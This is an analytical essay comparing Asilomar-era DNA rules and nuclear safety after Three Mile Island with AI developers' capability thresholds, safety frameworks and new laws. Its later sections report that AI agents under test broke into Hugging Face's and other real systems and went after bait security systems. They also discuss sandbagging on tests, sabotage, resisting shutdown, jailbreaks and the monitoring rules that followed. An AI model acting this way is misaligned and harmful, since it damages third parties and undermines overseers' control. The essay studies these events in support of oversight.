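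*Social Control of Technological Risks* raises the possibility that when knowledge is poor enough, a risk assessment is little more than a ritual, and scientists who go ahead may simply be lucky. That seems too pessimistic about recombinant DNA, because the polyoma experiments tested one of the main mechanisms people feared. But the experiments covered only one virus and one family of weakened bacteria. They gave much less reason to relax the rules for genes that make potent toxins, and the NIH kept stricter controls on those.

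Most of the strict containment was probably unnecessary, but requiring it in 1976 was reasonable. The guidelines were partly aimed at the wrong cause, and they did not become fixed. The Asilomar organizers left out some hazards, including deliberate misuse. The treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale. It is hard to blame Asilomar for that, since rules for university laboratories would not have stopped a military program.

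### Nuclear rules and the large pipe break

US nuclear experts first tried to protect the public by keeping people far from reactors. In the late 1940s, a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed an empty zone around each reactor with a radius, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of a 250-megawatt reactor, which needed five miles. The committee said its ignorance made such caution necessary. But the formula was unworkable even at Hanford, the huge government site where the US made plutonium. A reactor the size of the one at Three Mile Island would have needed about 17 miles.

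Regulators came to rely on engineering instead. Designers listed the accidents they considered credible, called design-basis accidents, and had to show that the plant could survive them. They chose these accidents by judgment because nobody could calculate the probabilities. General Electric tried to do so in 1953 and concluded within eight months that it could not get realistic figures, partly because its staff could not imagine all the ways a reactor might fail.

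Most of the attention went to one accident on the list, a break in one of the huge pipes carrying cooling water. The reactor would lose its water within seconds, and the fuel could melt even after the nuclear reaction had stopped, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat. By the mid-1970s, a plant's owner had to show that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F after such a break.

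A nuclear plant that could survive the worst break would not necessarily survive smaller ones, though it was natural to assume it would. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, explained why. A large break happens too fast for people to respond, so automatic equipment has to deal with it. A small leak develops slowly enough for operators to step in, and they may do the wrong thing.

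### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of how likely serious accidents were. Norman Rasmussen of MIT (not the Rasmussen who studied operators) led it. His team used fault trees, which start with a disaster and work backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the agency, wondered whether they dared begin before they knew how to do it.

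The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put a person's risk of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. But the study also found that small leaks, human error and disturbances such as the loss of a pump contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown.

After the study drew strong criticism, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation in 1975, asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered the study's method sound, but they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, and said it had greatly understated the uncertainty. They also warned, six months before the Three Mile Island accident, that neither the NRC's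 research nor its regulation adequately reflected the study's findings on small leaks and human error.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary. The same statement, which an NRC lawyer (Lewis, 1979, not the physicist) sent to the judges in a licensing case, supported wider use of risk assessment. Even so, a later head of reactor regulation recalled that the decision had a "chilling effect on the staff" (NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study*). The study's overall risk estimate deserved the criticism, but its ranking of accidents was more useful, because people can learn which failures deserve attention without knowing the exact odds of a meltdown.

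The industry's own record also gave little information about how often serious accidents would happen. US plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years with no known harm to the public, and the belief that they were safe had grown into a conviction. By the rule of three, 400 reactor-years without a serious accident only rules out rates above about one per 130 reactor-years. With 72 reactors operating, there could still be a serious accident about every two years.

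### The warning at Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank with water at the bottom and steam at the top that controls the pressure in the cooling system. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the reactor had. They were also trained never to let the tank fill completely with water, because without the cushion of steam the pressure could rise dangerously.

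A leak from the top of the pressurizer made its water level misleading. Water boils at a lower temperature as pressure falls. At about 2,200 pounds per square inch, near a reactor's normal pressure, it boils at about 650°F, but at 1,000 pounds it boils at about 545°F. Water at 580°F therefore turns to steam if the pressure drops from the first level to the second. Steam forming around the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators saw the high level and shut off the emergency pumps.

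The shift supervisor realized what was happening after about 20 minutes, and the crew closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and nothing serious followed. Over the next few months, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, warned that the same mistake at full power could uncover the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility also saw the danger. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC told other plants what operators should do.

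### Three Mile Island

The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. As at Davis-Besse, the water level rose, and the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Nobody realized for over two hours that the valve was open. Some of the fuel may have exceeded 4,000°F, and inspections in the 1980s found that about half of the core had melted.

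The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps running. It also blamed their training, a confusing procedure, the control room and the failure to pass on earlier warnings. The training met NRC standards, which the commission called "shallow," according to Time's *Energy*. The commission thought that the industry had come to equate following regulations with safety, and that the rules had become so complicated that complying with them took immense effort.

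Mike Derivan, the supervisor at Davis-Besse, thinks the commission was still too hard on the operators. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he writes that Babcock & Wilcox did not understand how its reactor would respond to a leak at the top of the pressurizer. He says the company's simulator training taught the wrong response, and a trainee who let the pressurizer fill could fail the exam. Derivan has a personal stake, since his crew shut off the pumps. But about a dozen operators at two plants made the same decision 18 months apart, so training is a much better explanation than individual carelessness. The commission did say that the NRC and the reactor's suppliers also lacked this understanding, but it gave the point less emphasis than Derivan would like.

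The large-break rules required emergency pumps that could have prevented the damage, and the plant held in nearly all of the dangerous radioactive iodine. About 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling system, while 13 to 17 curies escaped. The commission expected few or no deaths from cancer and judged that the main effect on health was severe but short-lived stress. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power as a success because several layers of protection made up for poor knowledge of how accidents would unfold. But the accident cost at least a billion dollars, and the focus on large breaks had left operators unprepared for the small leak that caused it.

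### Procedures based on symptoms

Before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators had to diagnose the cause of an emergency to know which steps of their emergency procedures to follow, as Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*. The procedures were no help in an accident nobody had foreseen. After Three Mile Island, the industry began to write procedures that start from the plant's present condition.

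The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) distinguishes four types of emergency procedure. The last column below is a simplified reconstruction of how each type would apply to Three Mile Island.

| Type of procedure | What operators need to know | What they might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Event-oriented | Which accident has happened | Identify the stuck valve and follow the procedure for it |
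| Symptom-oriented | Which readings are outside their limits | See that the pressure is too low and raise it |
| Function-oriented | Whether each safety function, such as cooling, is working | See from temperature and pressure together that the water is boiling, and add more |
| State-oriented | The condition of the whole plant, based on all its safety functions | Take the actions set out for a plant in that condition |

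People often call the last three types "symptom-based." They can cover unforeseen accidents because many different sequences of failures leave a plant in the same few conditions. A core short of water needs more, whether a pipe has broken or a valve has stuck. Operators can start to protect the core while someone else works out the cause.

Choosing the right symptoms still requires knowledge. At Three Mile Island, the high water level was a reason to add less water and the low pressure was a reason to add more, so a procedure that treated each reading separately could have given contradictory instructions. Temperature and pressure together would have shown that the water was boiling and that operators should add more. The control room displayed both, but nothing directly indicated that the combination meant boiling. Soon after the accident, the NRC told plants with this type of reactor to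 keep the emergency pumps on until the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point.

Event-oriented procedures can still give a better response when operators know what has happened, so the IAEA recommended using both kinds and resolving any contradictions between them. In one country, operators followed the event-oriented procedure while a technical adviser monitored the state of the whole plant and could order them to switch. The NRC also called for its own analyses of some accidents, to check the methods reactor manufacturers were using to write the new procedures. This was sensible, because Babcock & Wilcox had misunderstood its own reactor. Even good symptom-based procedures fail if operators cannot read the symptoms. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami cut power to many of the instruments, and workers had to connect car batteries to get readings.

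### Why the DNA rules were cheaper to correct

Biologists could test a feared infection on a few mice, but regulators could not run repeated meltdowns in full-size reactors. The NIH could also lower a containment level by publishing a new guideline, while changing a nuclear plant could mean rebuilding its control room. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC was reluctant to apply new standards to plants it had already licensed. If a problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license a new plant without solving it. Collingridge described this pattern, in which a technology becomes harder to change as it becomes established.

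An instruction to leave the pumps on would probably have prevented the meltdown at Three Mile Island. It would have taken perhaps a page, and several people knew enough to write it in 1978. They could recommend a change, but nobody had to answer them or make sure that the warning reached every plant. At Asilomar, by contrast, the people who worried about the experiments often also ran them and helped shape the rules.

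The DNA rules were also too strict, which people noticed because scientists who had to wait for a sealed laboratory had a reason to ask whether it was necessary. The nuclear rules paid too little attention to small leaks, but this inconvenienced nobody until a small leak destroyed a reactor. People who dislike a strict rule will press to relax it even when it is right, so the NIH needed the results of the mouse experiments as well as the complaints.

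## How AI developers' capability thresholds work

AI developers judge a model's risk by its abilities, much as the NIH judged the risk of gene-splicing experiments by the source of the DNA. They describe a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, at which they will add stronger safeguards. They publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, along with the tests they will run and the people who will decide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

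METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed policies of this kind and later compared companies' versions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies mostly worry about the same few risks, especially biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. They generally promise to test models in ways that draw out their full abilities, to protect dangerous models from theft, and to delay release until the safeguards are ready. They differ more in how they define danger and how firmly they commit.

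### From an imagined catastrophe to a threshold

To set a threshold, a developer imagines a catastrophe and works backward, much as nuclear engineers did with fault trees, though usually without calculating probabilities. It asks what stops people from causing the catastrophe today and which AI ability would remove that obstacle. It then chooses tests for that ability, specifies the safeguards a model with it would need, and decides who will judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

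OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, limits its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets a threshold for an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. Someone must be able to describe how the ability could lead to harm, tests must be able to track the ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

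The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, each might look only slightly more dangerous, and the total increase could be large before anyone objected.

Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information. It put an AI's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown on the same list because it had not yet worked out well enough how this would cause harm. It dropped political persuasion from the framework and deals with it through other policies.

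Requiring a test is a sensible way to avoid writing rules too early, but a hazard can be serious before anyone knows how to measure it. This was true of reactive chemicals when the EPA left them off its list.

### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. Both definitions refer to "hardened" systems, meaning systems deliberately made difficult to break into. The Critical definition also mentions zero-day exploits, attacks that use a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

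| Step | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined route to catastrophe | Attackers automate familiar kinds of attack and launch far more of them than defenders can handle | A single attacker, or the model itself, breaks into military, industrial or OpenAI systems by methods nobody has prepared for |
| Ability needed | Running whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets automatically, or automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Producing working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
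| Tests | Automated tests, then expert investigation if needed | The same |
| Required safeguards | Protection against theft of the model and, before release, against misuse; protection against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale use inside OpenAI | Sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release; until OpenAI has specified what these are, it must halt further development |
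| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, on the advice of an internal group | The same |

OpenAI was still using its definition of Critical in September 2026, when it first applied the label to a model. The definition may soon change, because the company is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

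The first tests are automated, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Testers give the model the best available tools and use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since somebody may later find a way to make the same model perform better.

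If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can ask experts to investigate further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this process for one model, Astra. The company began with a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the part of Chrome that runs website code. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

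These are realistic tests of real software, but someone still has to judge whether success on a browser and an operating system amounts to success on "many" critical systems. OpenAI's thresholds contain no number like the FAA's limits on engine shutdowns, so two careful experts could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with new laws, calls the decision a holistic judgment. It adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because the company could not rule out that it was.

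The safeguards must address the risk that a person might misuse the model and the risk that the model might cause harm by itself because it is misaligned, meaning that it acts in ways its developer did not intend. To prevent misuse, OpenAI can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, or give only trusted users access to its riskiest abilities. To protect against misalignment, OpenAI can restrict what the model can access and have another AI monitor what it does. OpenAI is supposed to choose how to measure how well each safeguard works and what level it must reach. The framework gives examples but no fixed checklist, and the overall standard is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

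OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can make a decision without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The people who decide know a great deal about the model, but the chief executive has commercial reasons to release it.

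### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy has changed more than OpenAI's. The company originally promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level, a promise restated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. It described the first three levels and left the higher ones for later, because nobody yet knew what safeguards such models would need.

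Anthropic (2026) reports that in March 2025 it added detail about which abilities would require more than third-level safeguards. The company never completed the series of safeguard levels. Instead, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, calls for developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, which is close to asking for a safety case. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough.

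The July version has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- having enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that a misaligned model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating or greatly speeding up research in important fields, including AI

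None of Anthropic's thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level for cyber, although it might still use other policies to restrict a model that reached that level.

Both companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they set it at different levels. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is whether a model makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress only to double, compared with both the rate it would expect without AI's help and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. AI must also plausibly account for much of the increase.

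In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. By the same arithmetic, a fivefold rate would mean 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. The companies use different baselines, so this comparison is rough, but Anthropic's speed test would probably trigger much earlier. Each company also has a second test based on what the model can do. Anthropic's is whether models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

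Anthropic is less definite about what happens next. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow "unilaterally". It reasons that if one careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. GovAI thinks it is better on balance to admit such limits than to retain promises that a company will not follow in practice. That is fair, but almost any company could point to its competitors and use Anthropic's argument to justify continuing.

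Anthropic promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk and announce it publicly, and it must remain more protective than the competitor.

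At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic can also be more cautious than its policy requires. In November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

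Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines the cyber level by whether a model gives attackers enough help to add severe expected harm. This definition is closer to what people care about than OpenAI's description of particular feats, but it is harder to test because testers must also estimate what attackers would do with the help. Google DeepMind runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a level. It also has a level for harmful manipulation, a subject close to the one OpenAI dropped.

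### Mostly rules about process

Sorted into the types of rule described at the start, most of what OpenAI and Anthropic promise concerns how they will make decisions.

| Type of provision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Goal rule | OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm; Anthropic aimed to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them |
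| Process rule | OpenAI must test models, report the results and have its advisory group review them; Anthropic must publish a report on risks every three to six months |
| Action rule | OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards; staff must use multi-factor authentication to reach its models |
| Left open on purpose | Anthropic's safeguards above the third level; OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models |

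Anyone can check whether Anthropic met its goal rule, which compared two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met it in October 2026, almost three months early. OpenAI's goal rule does not allow the same check, because the company has not said how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's requirement to halt development is the most forceful action rule, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard. This gives the company a strong incentive to work out the safeguards in advance, though it could also encourage the company to write a weak standard if the halt is delaying a valuable model.

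The process rules work only if someone can tell a good assessment from a bad one, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what makes one good. It wants third parties to set the standard eventually. For now, it requires an outside review of a report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has reached the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information.

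The rules are also easy to change. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. Some changes fixed ambiguities. For example, readers could have taken an earlier definition of faster AI research to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, which need not double the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to two of the four thresholds since the previous report. A company can learn quickly this way, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the company is correcting a threshold or moving it so that a model won't cross it.

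### Why ability stands in for risk

Developers use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for its risk because they can test capabilities before release and have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate risk directly. A model that cannot find a software flaw cannot help anyone exploit it. Until their models became more capable, developers could rely on this argument without showing that their safeguards worked.

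The risk from a model with a dangerous ability also depends on who can use it and how well potential targets are defended. Suppose 100 groups want to attack a power company, and each has a 1 percent chance of success. On average, one will succeed. If a model raises the chance to 10 percent, ten will. But if the developer keeps the same model away from 90 of the groups, the expected number falls to about two (10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9). It would fall further if the power company first used the model to find and fix its own security flaws.

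A test of ability also does not show what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Anthropic's sabotage threshold partly addresses this by including how much people rely on a model and what they let it access. OpenAI requires separate evidence about misalignment once a model reaches the High level in any of its areas. Models may also deliberately perform badly on a test. OpenAI suggests finding a test that overcomes this or using a cautiously high estimate of the model's ability.

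Capability thresholds do not cover every harm. OpenAI's criteria exclude damage that builds up slowly and that people could still repair, as well as any harm that falls short of thousands of serious casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other policies may cover these harms, but the thresholds alone give an incomplete picture of what a developer's models could do.

### What the law requires

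By early December 2026, some of these voluntary practices had become legal duties. GovAI says the company frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties in California, New York and Illinois.

| Law or code | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
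|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
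| EU code of practice | In use; companies choose whether to sign it | Write and follow a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks; report serious incidents |

Companies can sign the EU code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, but those duties are binding whether or not they sign.

None of the four laws seems to set a capability threshold. Their numbers mostly determine who is covered and which harms count. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. OSHA's standard for chemical plants used exact quantities in much the same way.

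OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, shows how company thresholds end up in legal documents. It sorts cyber abilities into three tiers, and the top two closely follow OpenAI's own definitions of High and Critical. But the legal requirements made OpenAI consider a wider range of risks. The document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a threshold far below the one in the company's own framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the EU code, but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not defined tiers for it.

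A published framework is harder to ignore once the law requires a company to follow it. The company can still rewrite the framework, but in California it must publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

Illinois's audits will add an outside check, but their value will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already plans an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether the results were good. Such a review could catch a company that skipped a test, but not one that ran every test and set the threshold too high.

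## What happened when AI models reached the thresholds

Between May 2025 and November 2026, AI developers had to apply their rules to real models in the three areas they worry about most: biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. They added safeguards but often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies. The main exception is METR's examination of internal data on AI research at Anthropic.

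### Biology

Anthropic first switched on its third-level safeguards in May 2025. It designed them to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, which are AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic had also planned slower checks on past conversations and a rapid response whenever someone found a jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards.

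Anthropic did not have proof that its models were dangerous enough to need these measures. In February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large trial of real laboratory work, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

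Doctors can still learn from cases of malignant hyperthermia in the 1960s because the human body has not changed since, but even clear results from a laboratory trial would have applied to an AI model that was about to be replaced. Anthropic added the safeguards while it was still unsure, which was sensible because they were a fairly small burden. But it had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, and it admits that its uncertainty left it with a weak case.

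OpenAI took a similar step in June 2025, as its models approached its High threshold for biology. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and worked with outside experts. Neither company has shown that its safeguards stopped anyone from making a weapon, and it is hard to see how either could, since such attacks are very rare anyway.

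Anthropic was also slow to notice a fault in its safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers on the company's report of the same name, says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic then raised its earlier assessment of this risk, but still rated it no higher than low. The threshold had prompted Anthropic to add a safeguard, but someone also had to keep checking that it worked, as Hale and Borys would have advised. Anthropic disclosed the gap in one of its risk reports, which counts in favor of the reports.

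### The Hugging Face incident and the rules that followed

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models raised their scores on a set of hacking challenges from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent that November. OpenAI warned that future models might reach its High threshold for cyberattacks, and in February 2026 it began to treat one model as having reached it.

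Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks, but in April it limited its Mythos Preview model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). So a company can be cautious about a hazard that its thresholds don't cover, though the thresholds don't require it to be.

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

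One outside expert told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, the models in the July incident had already reached its Critical threshold. But the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Fortune reported that such vague wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. It later announced a different model as its first Critical one, so it had evidently not classified the models in the incident as Critical.

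That suggests a weakness in the framework. Its strictest rules applied to Critical models, but models that OpenAI rated lower had already broken into another company. Many of its protections also applied to models that customers used, but the break-in happened during a test, before release. Developers test dangerous abilities so that they can act before anyone is hurt, but this test caused harm. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident.

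OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also said it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond" its current framework, and it described several new rules.

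| Subject | New rule | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Any work that runs code written by a model needs stronger barriers, and a single break-in must not be enough to reach the internet | Mostly a goal rule |
| Monitoring | Monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model uses tools, if it is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Action rule |
| Response to the most serious alerts | If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work | Action rule |
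| Behavior during training | Staff need stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended | Goal rule, with no stated level |

These rules are more exact than most of the framework, probably because OpenAI now knew of a specific failure to prevent. Before the incident, it had mainly monitored internal use of its advanced models and the training runs that seemed riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. The new monitors start with quick checks of the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitors add about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work they watch.

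The response rule rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to investigate. Even if everyone met these targets, an hour could pass before anyone stopped a real problem. AI agents can do a lot in an hour, so the rule depends heavily on the barriers holding in the meantime.

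After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios. BASF apparently missed this kind of warning before Oppau, and other nuclear plants never received one after Davis-Besse. Anthropic's finding also suggests that developers had been missing such events. The absence of known break-ins before July was poor evidence that their tests were safe, because nobody seems to have been looking carefully enough.

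METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI is the main source on the pause and the new rules, and it has reasons to present its response favorably. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* asked whether OpenAI's next framework would make these emergency measures permanent. Until the framework includes them, OpenAI can drop them more easily than it could drop a published requirement.

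### OpenAI's first Critical model

While OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in, a few days of tests in early August showed that Astra, an unreleased model, was much better at hacking than earlier ones. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

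OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. Its announcements describe only a partial halt. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. Four days later, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so by the time a halt was clearly required, OpenAI had already decided that it could end.

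The threshold was still of some use. OpenAI took "cannot rule out" as a reason to act, so it could add protections before settling exactly what Critical meant. It also accepted weeks of delay and considerable cost. But the same company wrote the threshold, ran the tests, strengthened the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient, and the last three steps took only about a month.

The evidence that Astra was dangerous was fairly strong. According to OpenAI, the model got a perfect score on the public benchmark. During the second benchmark, with the 20 newer flaws, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In the experts' tests, it broke out of the hardened browser and took full control of the hardened operating system.

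The evidence for the safeguards is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5 percent of OpenAI's prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if refusals were the only protection, and each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, watches for suspicious accounts, and at first planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

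OpenAI also tested whether models would repeat something like the July break-in. It gave them extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and left surrounding security systems as bait. In tests without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, by the statistical rule of three. It could be higher if Astra behaves differently when a task looks like a test.

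OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and some AI safety organizations test Astra, but its September 1 announcement includes no results from them. On September 3, OpenAI (2026) published a safety overview of the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra. The company had released the model by November.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic had trouble applying its AI research threshold well before any model clearly reached it. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force. But it said that ruling out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its more capable models so that it would not have to rely on those judgments alone.

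METR reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments, usually with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had published a weaker argument than its own policy was supposed to produce, though the conclusion may still have been right. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

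By August, Anthropic's models scored so well on its best research tasks that it could no longer use the tests to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. The company therefore relied more on estimates of how much AI had sped up its research as a whole. Its threshold was a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and it said in its public risk report that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two.

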